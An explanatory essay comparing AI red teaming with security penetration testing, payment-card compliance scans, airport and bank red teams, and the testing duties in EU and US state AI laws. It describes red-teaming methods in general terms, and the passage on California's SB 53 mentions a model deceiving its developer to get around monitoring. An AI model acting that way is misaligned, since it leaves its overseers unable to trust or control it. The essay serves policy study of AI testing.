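# When AI red teaming becomes a compliance ritual, and how to tell

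## What red teaming, penetration testing and bug bounties are

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system, to make it behave harmfully or to defeat its safeguards, so that its owner can learn of the flaws and deal with them. A safeguard is any measure against harmful use or behaviour, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output or checking who holds an account. Developers of large AI models publish accounts of their red teaming as evidence that a model is safe enough to release, and lawmakers increasingly ask for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers could try and what the developer did with their findings. Some exercises are closer to a ceremony, held because somebody expects a test, than to a real attack.

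AI red teaming got its name and much of its method from computer security, where organisations have paid people to break into their systems for decades. Computer security has a long record of both thorough and superficial tests.

### Four kinds of security test

A vulnerability assessment is a mostly automated search for known flaws. Scanning software checks a list of machines and reports, for example, which ones run an outdated program with a published weakness. In a penetration test, hired testers also exploit the flaws they find. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes assessors who, "typically working under specific constraints", try to defeat a system's security features. The constraints include an end date and a scope, which sets what the testers may attack, which harms count and which methods they may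 use.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), a manual for businesses that handle payment cards, shows how much more labour a penetration test takes than a scan. A scan takes seconds or minutes per machine. A penetration test is largely manual, lasts days or weeks, and may grow if the testers uncover something nobody had listed. Testers may start with full knowledge of the system's design (a white-box test), some knowledge (grey-box) or none (black-box). The Council thought black-box tests were poor value for its purposes, because testers need extra time and money to work out what the client could have told them.

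At the end, the client gets a report. Each documented flaw is called a finding, and each finding has a severity, meaning how much harm it could cause. A report with no serious findings is called a clean report. Under *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the UK government's guidance for its own digital services, the report should cover both the severity of each weakness and how easily an attacker could exploit it.

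A red team exercise has a wider target. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The team may phone employees under a false name or walk into the building. The defenders usually get no warning, partly to test whether they notice.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. It may be open to everyone or only to researchers the client has selected. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, a 2020 order from the US cybersecurity agency to other federal agencies, says that money attracts people who might not otherwise look for flaws, but may also attract many poor reports.

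| | Who attacks | What they may attack | Pay | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessment | Scanning software, with a person checking the results | Machines and applications on an agreed list | A licence or a modest fee | A ranked list of known flaws |
| Penetration test | A few hired testers, sometimes the client's own staff | Systems within the scope, for days or weeks | Usually a fee for the job, whatever the testers find | A report on each flaw and how far the testers could exploit it |
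| Red team exercise | A team playing a realistic attacker | The organisation as a whole, often including staff and buildings | A salary or a fee | An account of how far the team got and who noticed |
| Bug bounty | Anyone, or invited researchers | Products and flaw types on the programme's list | A reward per valid flaw | Separate reports over time, of uneven quality |

### From war games to chatbots

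Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that they say the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used red for the Soviet Union in simulations it ran for the US government. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to test classified computer systems, and in the 1990s "tiger teams" of hired specialists similarly tested the security of other organisations.

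Red teaming also gained a second, broader meaning. After the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failures in Iraq, the CIA and the US Army set up units and courses to challenge assumptions, with or without a simulated attack. The writer Micah Zenko uses the term for any structured attempt to understand an institution or its rivals through simulations, vulnerability probes and alternative analysis. NDU Press (2017), reviewing Zenko's book, pointed out that the term usually has the narrower meaning of looking at a problem as the adversary would.

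AI developers took the term "red teaming" from computer security and changed its meaning. In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON held a public red-teaming competition, co-hosted by the White House, in which thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tasks included getting a model to state a wrong answer to a mathematics problem with confidence or to reveal a (fake) credit card number. Participants did this by typing prompts, not by breaking into systems. CSET observed that such work is closer to stress testing than to what a security red team does, since it leaves out attacks such as stealing the model or tampering with its training data. Google and NVIDIA had by then described AI red teaming that did include more traditional attacks. So when a company says only that it "red-teamed" a model, it could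 mean that testers attempted an intrusion or that they spent an afternoon typing prompts.

Majumdar and colleagues instead object that AI red teaming dropped the contrarian part of the tradition. Testers look for flaws in a finished model, but nobody asks them whether the project was a good idea.

### What AI red teams have done

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early comparison. It collected public accounts of six exercises. Five were company tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two early versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the sixth was the DEF CON competition. The models in the company tests are now several generations old, but the study's categories are still useful.

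AI red teaming has used experts, crowds and other language models as attackers. Some developers picked experts in fields such as national security, law or medicine, gave them few limits on time or computing power, and sometimes let them test a version of the model without its safeguards. In two cases the testing lasted six or seven months before release. Other exercises used paid online workers or conference visitors, who had access only to the model's ordinary interface and spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. In others, a language model wrote attack prompts in bulk and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flagged offensive replies.

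Each choice affected what the exercise could find. Crowd workers with limited time kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so the harder kinds might not be tested at all. The automated method depended on the classifier, which was trained on only certain kinds of offensive reply. Experts tested in more depth, but only in the areas for which they had been recruited. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts for GPT-4, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the branch of internet companies that handles abuse.

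Feffer and colleagues found no shared definition of red teaming across the six exercises. Some teams tested for one named risk, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some did a single round, while others used early results to choose the next target. Concrete examples of the harmful behaviour were published in only three of the six cases. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one exercise, while OpenAI and DeepMind published selected examples. In some of the remaining cases, the organisers judged the details too sensitive to share. Every exercise found problems, but none led the developers to withhold the model. The developers proposed or applied various remedies, but often described them in too little detail for an outsider to tell whether they had worked.

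The researchers concluded from this that red teaming risked becoming an "approval-stamping process", and that treating it as an answer to every worry about AI came close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. They also drew up a list of questions for future exercises.

The six cases show a problem with disclosure: in 2023, readers of the published accounts often could not tell a serious exercise from an empty one. This is a narrower finding than the charge that red teaming was pure theatre. Feffer and colleagues worked from public documents and acknowledged that they could not see everything the companies did. They also reported that in every case red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, which would be unlikely if the exercises were only for show. And a developer that repairs a model before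 releasing it has responded to the test, even if it never withheld the model.

### Ritual and pressure

A test is a compliance ritual if no result could have changed what the organisation did. If the system held up and nothing changed, the test was still not a ritual, provided that a bad result would have had consequences.

The opposite quality is adversarial pressure, the degree to which a test could find serious flaws if they exist and force a response to them. An organisation's tests can do one without the other, as a case from airport security shows.

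After the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a small red team to smuggle fake bombs past airport screeners. The FAA's local offices already ran routine tests. In those tests, inspectors put the fake bomb in an uncluttered bag where the X-ray operator could readily see it, partly out of "fairness" to the airlines, according to a 2003 letter to the President from the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers. The red team hid its devices among other objects, as a terrorist might. At Frankfurt in 1996, screeners missed the devices in all of the first 13 suitcases. The team paused to let the airlines improve, then came back and got another 18 through.

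The routine tests could hardly produce alarming results. The red team produced them for years, but headquarters received its reports without tracking whether anyone fixed the problems. Headquarters also did not routinely pass its letters of correction to the local offices responsible for follow-up. A member of the team, Bogdan Dzakovic, alleged a deliberate cover-up. The Transportation Department's inspector general found gross mismanagement but not a deliberate cover-up, which suggests that testing can become a ritual without anyone intending it.

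Even the FAA programme was not entirely a ritual. The inspector general's office told the Special Counsel that FAA managers had expected the Frankfurt failures and wanted the figures to persuade Congress to pay for better detection machines, which airports later got. Local managers also used X-ray images of the test bags to train screeners. In most exercises, the organisation would probably act on some results and ignore others. The problem continued after the FAA team. In 2003 the head of the agency that took over airport screening promised that the old way of working was gone, according to a U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) press release. More recently, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* described a classified report on undercover tests of the same agency's checkpoints that had drawn no response after five months.

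### How far the comparison with security holds

In both penetration testing and AI red teaming, the client usually chooses the testers, sets the scope, pays the bill and reads the report first. It is paying to find problems, but a serious finding may mean an expensive repair or a late launch, while a clean report pleases customers and regulators. Feffer and colleagues saw this conflict in AI, where a company's own team may never recommend blocking a release, and an outside team that would recommend it often has no power to block the release itself.

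The technical similarity is more disputed. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming is a branch of security red teaming and should adopt its rules of engagement, which set in advance what both sides may do. They reason that an AI product is a model inside many layers of ordinary software, and that attackers target the weakest point wherever it is. Others argue that AI systems are fundamentally different from ordinary software and need their own bounties and channels for reporting flaws. This dispute matters less than it seems for judging whether a test put pressure on a company, because the conflict of interest exists either way. But some differences between models and ordinary software do affect how to interpret a test's results.

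Most software flaws can be reproduced once a tester knows the steps, but a chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that fails now may work on the next attempt. Suppose a prompt produces the harmful behaviour in 1% of runs. The chance that 100 independent runs all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a tester needs about 300 runs to bring that chance below 5%. AI testers therefore often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour. A finding that the model refused a prompt is weak evidence unless it includes the number of attempts.

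AI flaws are also harder to repair than software flaws, which a programmer can often close with a small change to the code. Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix; for over a decade, researchers have studied images that fool image classifiers, with little progress. A developer can retrain the model, but this usually changes other behaviour too. Feffer and colleagues cite work in which models trained to avoid harmful answers also refused to give information about buying a can of coke. The difference is one of degree, since some security flaws have no complete fix either. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general patch, so the industry blocks particular attacks where it can and adds further layers of defence. Partial repair of this kind is closer to the norm for AI, so "did they fix it?" is too crude a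 question to ask about a red-team finding.

The last difference is that people disagree about what counts as harm from an AI model. This may be the most convenient difference for a company that wants a ritual, because the company can reply to an unwelcome finding that it is not a flaw, and will sometimes be right. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers on attacking AI models by the kind of risk studied. They found that 69 studied risks on which reasonable people differ, such as hate speech or violent images, and only 19 studied risks they thought everybody would reject, such as leaking private data. Even instructions for making a bomb are a doubtful case, since related information is on Wikipedia. Gillespie and colleagues add that AI companies rarely discuss how they decide what is harmful, or whether their teams are the right people to judge. Security firms also argue about severity,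 but they have a public scoring system, and few clients would deny that it is harmful for a stranger to read their customers' card numbers.

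## How mandatory security testing created a market for reports

Computer security has had compulsory testing for more than twenty years, long enough to show how buyers and sellers adapt to it. The best-documented case is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), first released in 2004, which the large card brands impose by contract on every business that handles card data. Many of these businesses would probably never have chosen to buy a security test. They mainly need the tester to provide proof that a test took place.

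### From a duty to a document

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) explains that a shop that takes cards online must send regular compliance reports to the bank that receives its payments to keep its account there. The bank does not watch the security tests and cannot repeat them for thousands of shops. It can only read the reports, so shops look for a report to buy.

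Most small shops employ nobody who can judge the quality of a security test. When a report lists few flaws, they can't tell whether their systems are secure or the tester hardly looked. They can easily compare fees, though, so a firm that spends two weeks on a test has to shorten it or lose customers to a firm that spends two days and charges less. The longer test also finds more flaws, which the shop then has to pay to fix.

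In this example with invented prices, a shop has one serious flaw. A thin test for £4,000 would miss it, while a thorough one for £20,000 would find it, and the repair would cost another £10,000. The shop gets the same certificate from either test. If the flaw stays, there is a 5% chance of a break-in during the year, which would cost the shop £200,000 and its customers and their banks £600,000.

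| Invented figures | Thin test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | £4,000 | £20,000 |
| Repair | £0 | £10,000 |
| Shop's expected loss from a break-in | £10,000 | £0 |
| **Total for the shop** | **£14,000** | **£30,000** |
| Other people's expected loss | £30,000 | £0 |
| **Total for everyone** | **£44,000** | **£30,000** |

Counting everyone's costs, the thorough test is £14,000 cheaper. But the shop saves £16,000 by choosing the thin one, because most of the damage would fall on other people.

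A shop that would itself lose £600,000 in a break-in has an expected loss of £30,000 from the flaw, so it would rather pay £30,000 for the thorough test and the repair than face an expected cost of £34,000 with the thin test. But it cannot tell which testers are thorough. If half the firms charging £20,000 deliver a thin test, the expensive option costs the shop £40,000 on average, and it too should buy the cheap test. With these figures, the higher price is worth paying only if the shop is more than 80% sure of getting a thorough test.

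The economist George Akerlof described this effect in 1970 with the example of used cars. When buyers cannot tell which cars are good, sellers of good cars cannot get a fair price and leave the market. Security testing has a further problem because some buyers would not want a thorough test even if they could recognise one.

### What buyers and sellers reported

The fullest study of this market is a 2016 UK paper, *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, by Knowles, Baron and McGarr. It draws on interviews with 54 people: 32 who sold tests, 15 clients and 9 representatives of bodies that set or enforce requirements (two people counted in more than one group). Most of the problems it describes arise at the start and the end of a job.

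At the start, buyers and sellers did not agree on what a penetration test was. The main difference between a penetration test and a vulnerability assessment is that the tester exploits the flaws, but some firms by default only reasoned about what an attacker could do with them. Interviewees widely complained that firms sold vulnerability assessments as penetration tests, although the researchers gave no count. One client found the market so opaque that "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Testers said clients chose mainly on price, and one described clients as "just looking for a tick in the box".

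Penalties made some buyers want less testing. To join the government's shared network, UK public bodies had to pass a test under a scheme called CHECK. Several clients told the researchers that other public bodies deliberately narrowed the scope of these tests so that fewer problems would be found, and two testing firms had heard the same. One client wanted a wide scope because a single broad test cost less than separate compulsory and voluntary tests.

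One client said that the final reports were "often basically a Nessus output in PDF format". Nessus is a widely used scanning program. Only nine of the 32 sellers said that they gave clients a working demonstration of each flaw, which the client could rerun to check a repair. Most offered a retest instead, usually for an extra fee, and one seller called leaving out the demonstrations a "business decision". Clients were also partly to blame, because many repaired only the instance in the report and left the cause alone, so the same flaws came back in the next yearly test.

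Small clients were the happiest with their reports. Larger ones, which usually had more technical staff, saw much more variation in quality. This would make sense if only experts can recognise a bad report, though small clients may also have had simpler systems.

These are opinions, and the study did not measure how many flaws tests missed. Sellers were satisfied with their own reports and harshly critical of their rivals' reports. The researchers worked with the British Standards Institution and ended by recommending more standardisation. They also asked less about the attack itself, because testers were known to dislike the idea of standardising it, which partly explains why they found the problems at the start and end of a test. Still, buyers and sellers described the same confusion about what was on offer, even though they have opposite interests in a sale.

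### Six certificates for a flawed shop

Rahaman and colleagues measured the quality of compliance scans by building an online shop with 35 known flaws and counting how many the scans caught. An outside scan could in principle detect 29 of them. The researchers ordered scans from six commercial services, four of them on the approved list of the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains PCI DSS. These were the automated vulnerability scans that PCI DSS requires every three months, not penetration tests. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the service required and ordered another, until the shop passed.

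Rahaman and colleagues got a certificate from all six services while the shop still had serious flaws.

| Service (the researchers withheld the names) | Price per year | On the approved list | Detectable flaws left in the certified shop, of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,190 | Yes | 7 |
| B | $250 | Yes | 15 |
| C | $2,995 | Yes | 18 |
| D | $495 | Yes | 18 |
| E | $236 | No | 20 |
| F | $804 | No | 25 |

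Price was a poor guide to quality. Services C and D used the same scanning system, so C's customers paid six times as much as D's for the same result. Service B cost $250 and left fewer flaws than C, which cost $2,995.

Some of the failures were technical. All six services missed a flaw in the login pages that let an attacker send commands to the database, and such flaws are hard to detect from outside. Other failures look more like leniency. All six noticed that the shop's database was reachable from the open internet, which should mean an automatic fail under the Council's guidelines, but only two demanded a repair. The researchers attribute this to competition, since a strict service may lose customers to a lenient one.

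The Council has some defences against this. Before approving vendors, it tests them on flawed systems of its own, which it changes so that vendors cannot learn the answers. It also told the researchers that it warns or removes vendors after feedback from their customers. This feedback is probably a weak check, because customers have little reason to complain about a certificate that was too easy to get.

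The experiment covered only six services, as they were in 2019. The researchers also ran a lighter check on 1,203 real websites that took card payments, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. However, the researchers assumed, without confirming it, that most of the sites had passed a scan. A single weakness also accounts for much of the 86%, because 63% of the sites loaded code from elsewhere without checking whether it had been altered.

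### What PCI DSS requires of a penetration test

The rules for penetration tests are stricter than those for scans in some ways and looser in others. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), version 4.0.1, requires a business to run a penetration test at least once every 12 months and after any significant change to its systems. Testers must attack from inside and outside the network and cover the whole boundary of the systems that hold card data. The business must correct the exploitable flaws, then repeat the test to confirm the repairs.

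In its guidance, the Council also rejects the common shortcut of only trying to exploit what a scan has found, which it considers inadequate as a penetration test. It says a test that finds nothing is typically a sign of "shortcomings of the penetration tester" and does not reflect well on the business.

But the business keeps a good deal of control. It writes the testing method, which must include certain elements, and ranks the findings by its own assessment of risk. It may use its own staff as testers if they are qualified and organisationally independent. Testers don't need the Council's approval, although the vendors that run the quarterly external scan do. *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr) noted this difference in an earlier version of the rules. This is odd, because an automated scan is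 much easier to check than a skilled tester's work.

To check compliance, an assessor reads the test's agreed scope and results and interviews staff, so the evidence is again mostly a document. According to Rahaman and colleagues, only businesses with more than about a million card transactions a year face an on-site audit, and not all of them do. The rest scan their systems and fill in a questionnaire about themselves. CompliancePoint's *PCI DSS v4.0 Vulnerability Scanning and Penetration Testing Requirements* shows that some versions of the questionnaire require no penetration test, such as the one for shops that type card details into another company's payment page on an isolated computer.

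A business could follow every line of such a standard and still be insecure. For *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues read three US standards line by line and asked what could go wrong in an organisation that did exactly what the text required. They found 148 problems: 81 in the tax authority's rules for handling tax data, 46 in PCI DSS (version 3.2, from 2016) and 21 in a standard for electricity companies. PCI DSS had the fewest problems for its length, with about one for every 18 controls, against roughly one for every four in the other two.

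Four outside experts checked 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought 10 plausible and rejected 3. The sample leaned towards the most serious problems, and a single expert checked all those from PCI DSS, so the result does not show that three-quarters of the full list would be confirmed. The assumption that organisations do the bare minimum is also pessimistic. New York City's cyber agency, for instance, had extra defences that addressed several of the problems. But all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as checklists, which makes the assumption realistic for at least some organisations.

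Several of the problems show how a rule can discourage testing or repair. Stevens and colleagues noted that PCI DSS set no deadline for repairing what penetration testers had found. An assessor told them that organisations often put off repairs, then assigned one or two people to them full-time for the last 30 to 40 days before an inspection. The 2024 version ties repairs to the business's own view of the risk, but still sets no fixed deadline for repairing penetration-test findings. In two other places, PCI DSS required extra audit checks only for businesses that had installed a certain security measure, so a business could avoid the checks by not installing it.

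The electricity companies had a stronger reason not to look for problems. Their regulator can fine them up to $1 million a day, and it fined companies even for violations they had found and reported themselves. One of the experts, who had helped write those rules, thought this encouraged companies to do as little as possible. A company that takes extra precautions may discover problems it then has to pay for.

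### Threat-led tests of banks

Financial regulators have designed a more thorough kind of compulsory test, the threat-led test, in which testers attack a live organisation by imitating attackers known to threaten it. The UK's scheme, CBEST, began in 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a regulator can request a test as part of its normal supervision or after an incident, and a bank can also ask for one.

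A CBEST test starts with a small control group inside the bank that knows about the exercise, while the bank's defenders do not. The bank and the regulator agree on a scope centered on the most important services. An outside intelligence firm then works out who would plausibly attack the bank and how, and a second team of accredited specialists attempts those attacks on the live systems. Afterwards the bank writes a repair plan, and its supervisors track the repairs.

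STAR-FS, a lighter scheme introduced in 2024, extends the method to more financial firms, which largely run the tests themselves. These tests also depend on surprise, so under the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Threat Intelligence Maturity Assessment Guide* (2024), a firm fills in an optional assessment of its own intelligence work only after the attack, when the questions can't alert staff. Under guidance from CREST, an industry body that accredits testing firms, a financial firm that starts its own test may notify its supervisors, ask for their views on scope, and send them a summary of the results with its repair plan.

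The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018 and let national authorities decide whether to adopt it. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial institutions that the authorities select to undergo a threat-led test, normally at least every three years. TIBER-EU now serves as guidance on how to run the test.

| | PCI DSS penetration test | CBEST | DORA, following TIBER-EU |
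|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The business, within the standard's list of required elements | The bank, with the regulator's agreement | The institution, with the authority's approval |
| Who may test | Qualified staff or an outside firm, with no accreditation | Accredited outside firms | Outside firms at least every third test, and always for the largest banks |
| Do the defenders know? | No rule | No | No |
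| Who supervises repairs | The business, with an assessor checking in some cases | The bank's supervisors | The authority, which receives the findings and the repair plan |

The main difference from the payment-card market is who reads the report. A shop's bank wants to see that the shop has passed, whereas a financial supervisor wants to hear the bad news because it will have to deal with the consequences if a large bank fails. The supervisor also takes part in the test from the beginning, so it does not have to judge the test's quality from the finished report.

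The published results suggest that these tests do find weaknesses. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 tests, in which the attackers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per test. (A tactic is one step in an attack, such as stealing a password or moving from one machine to another.) Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as systems without current security updates, passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders, and helpdesks that did little to check who was calling. In the same round, the banks rated their own handling of intelligence about attackers, and their scores beat their targets in every area. The tests and the self-ratings measure different things, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on self-assessment.

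The Bank of England did not publish the number of failed attempts, how serious each success was, or which bank had which problem, so outsiders cannot tell from the figures whether any particular bank has improved. The same kinds of weakness return from year to year. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quoted the regulators as saying that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences. Different banks take the test each year, so this does not necessarily mean that tested banks failed to make repairs. But the Bank warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place, and it advises firms to check that a repair has reduced the risk.

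### The case for minimum testing

Thirteen tests a year might be enough for a country's most important banks, but nobody could run such a scheme for every shop that takes cards. Without cursory tests, small shops would often not be tested at all.

Even the laxest service in the certification experiment did some good. The researchers' shop began with a database whose administrator account had no password and was open to the whole internet, a flaw that takes almost no skill to exploit. None of the six services would certify the shop until the researchers fixed that flaw and a setting that let any visitor browse the site's folders.

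The survey of 1,203 real sites fits this picture. It found neither of those two flaws on any site, but 14% of the sites sent sensitive information without encryption, which all six services had missed, and 5% exposed their database to the internet, which four of the six had let pass. Scanning would produce this pattern if shops fixed only the flaws that the services required them to fix. But the evidence is weak. A third flaw that all six services had rejected still appeared on 4% of the sites, and the first two may be rare simply because modern software comes with safer settings. The survey also had no comparison group of unscanned shops.

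The bank tests lend some indirect support to the use of cheap scans. If attackers can get into a large bank through a missing security update, a scan that lists missing updates is worth having, although it would not find the passwords in the spreadsheet. Interviewees also told Knowles and colleagues that smaller organisations had learned more about testing through their regular audits over the previous three to five years, so a superficial first test may make a better one more likely later.

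But a minimum requirement can also lead some organisations to test less than they otherwise would. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 shops have ten flaws each, and that a thin test finds three of the ten while a thorough one finds nine. If a new rule leads every shop to buy the thin test, the tests find 300 flaws. Without the rule, some shops would have bought the thorough test and the rest would have bought none. If 20 shops would have tested thoroughly, they would have found 180 flaws, so the rule helps. If 40 would have, the total would have been 360, so the rule does harm. The rule starts to do harm when more than a third of the shops would have tested thoroughly without it.

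None of these studies measured that share. It is probably low among small shops, so the case for a minimum is fairly good there. The case is weaker for the developers of the largest AI models, because there are only a few of them, they can afford thorough tests, and several ran long red-team exercises before any law required them.

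## What AI laws and company commitments require

The EU AI Act is the only European or US law on advanced AI models that expressly requires adversarial testing. California's law, and the New York and Illinois laws modelled on it, require developers to publish a plan for managing risk and follow it. The US federal government relies on guidance and voluntary tests. How much pressure any of these rules can put on developers depends on whether the test must be adversarial, who sets its scope, who may carry it out, who sees the result and what happens if it is bad.

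### The EU's duty to test

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failures could do large-scale harm. Their developers must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must do this testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks, so a developer that found a serious flaw and ignored it would probably be breaking the law.

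Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not set a minimum test length or number of attempts. It also does not specify who must do the testing, and Recital 114, an explanatory passage in the Act, allows "internal or independent external testing".

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of the missing detail. The Code is voluntary, as CSET points out, but a developer that does not follow it must show the European Commission another adequate way of meeting the duty. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, companies that sign must give qualified independent evaluators "adequate access" to assess their models. A developer is exempt if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption looks easier to abuse. A developer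 that offers a low fee and a short deadline may well find no qualified evaluator willing to accept, although the Commission could dispute whether its efforts were reasonable.

Signatories send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They also agree to release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, by criteria they largely set themselves. The public may see much less. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories publish summaries only when needed to reduce risks, and not for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer".

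The duty to test has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. After four months, it is too early to say how strictly the Commission will enforce the duty.

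### California and the laws modelled on it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

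The framework has to cover ten subjects, including "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The law doesn't contain the words "red team" or "adversarial". When a large developer releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It seems the developer can comply by reporting that none were involved. The developer can put all this in its system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, and may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

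The law does not forbid releasing a model that did badly in a test. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be about $300 million, or 3%.

A bad test result also doesn't count as a "critical safety incident", which the developer would have to report to the state within 15 days. Most such incidents involve actual harm. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but not if it does so in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. This exclusion is sensible, because developers might stop looking for successful attacks if they had to file an incident report for each one. But the state may therefore learn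 of a serious finding only from the developer's summaries or from a whistleblower, whom the law protects.

An earlier draft of California's *SB 53* required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, late enough for an industry of AI auditors to grow, according to the California Assembly's committee analysis. The legislature dropped the audit requirement before passing the law.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that this law, too, lost the third-party audit requirement that earlier drafts contained.

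The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) imposes duties similar to California's, but some of its wording is stronger. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, where California's law says only "approaches". Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can add reporting and publication rules, so New York could require developers to disclose more about red teaming without passing another law.

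Illinois kept the audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the governor signed the law in July 2026 and that, starting in 2028, developers must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

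A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage barred the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. Developers could pay for the audit, but the payment could not depend on the result. The auditor could see unredacted documents, but the developer could require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and could restrict note-taking.

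Such an audit could catch a developer that promised a red-team exercise and never held one, but it might miss an exercise that was too easy. The auditor has to compare what the developer did with the law and the developer's own framework, and has no duty to attack the model. Payment-card industry assessors are in much the same position when they check a penetration test by reading its scope and results.

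### Federal guidance and voluntary tests

No US federal law requires a developer to red-team a model before releasing it. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024), a companion to its framework for managing AI risks, recommends red teaming, but compliance is voluntary. The state laws may give this advice some indirect force, because they require a developer to describe how it incorporates national standards into its own framework. A developer that promises in that framework to follow NIST's advice could be fined for not doing so.

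A 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In June 2026 Trump signed EO 14409, an order on testing whether advanced models can hack. The White House completed the testing framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the government is inviting developers to take part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). Participation is voluntary, which perhaps made the order easier to welcome.

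According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models reach it. The government then asks for up to 30 days' access to those models before their developers give them to "trusted partners", the firms that get them early.

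These tests measure how well a model can attack other systems, not whether an outsider can defeat the model's safeguards, so they are not red teaming in the usual sense. Two models with the same hacking ability could get the same result even if one refused nearly every criminal request and the other refused none.

### When a document is enough

| Rule | Must the test be adversarial? | Who sets the scope? | Who may test? | Who sees the result? | What follows from a bad result? |
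|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The developer, but methods must reflect the state of the art | Staff or outsiders | The Commission, if it asks | A duty to reduce the risk, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | The developer, within the Code's terms | Staff, plus independent evaluators unless an exemption applies | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | No release unless the developer judges the risk acceptable |
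| California's SB 53 | No | The developer | Anyone the developer chooses | The public, in a summary | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | The developer | Anyone the developer chooses | The public, in a summary | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
| Illinois's law (main duties from 2028) | No | The developer | Anyone the developer chooses | The public, in a summary, and the compliance auditor | Whatever the framework promises, with an auditor reporting breaches |
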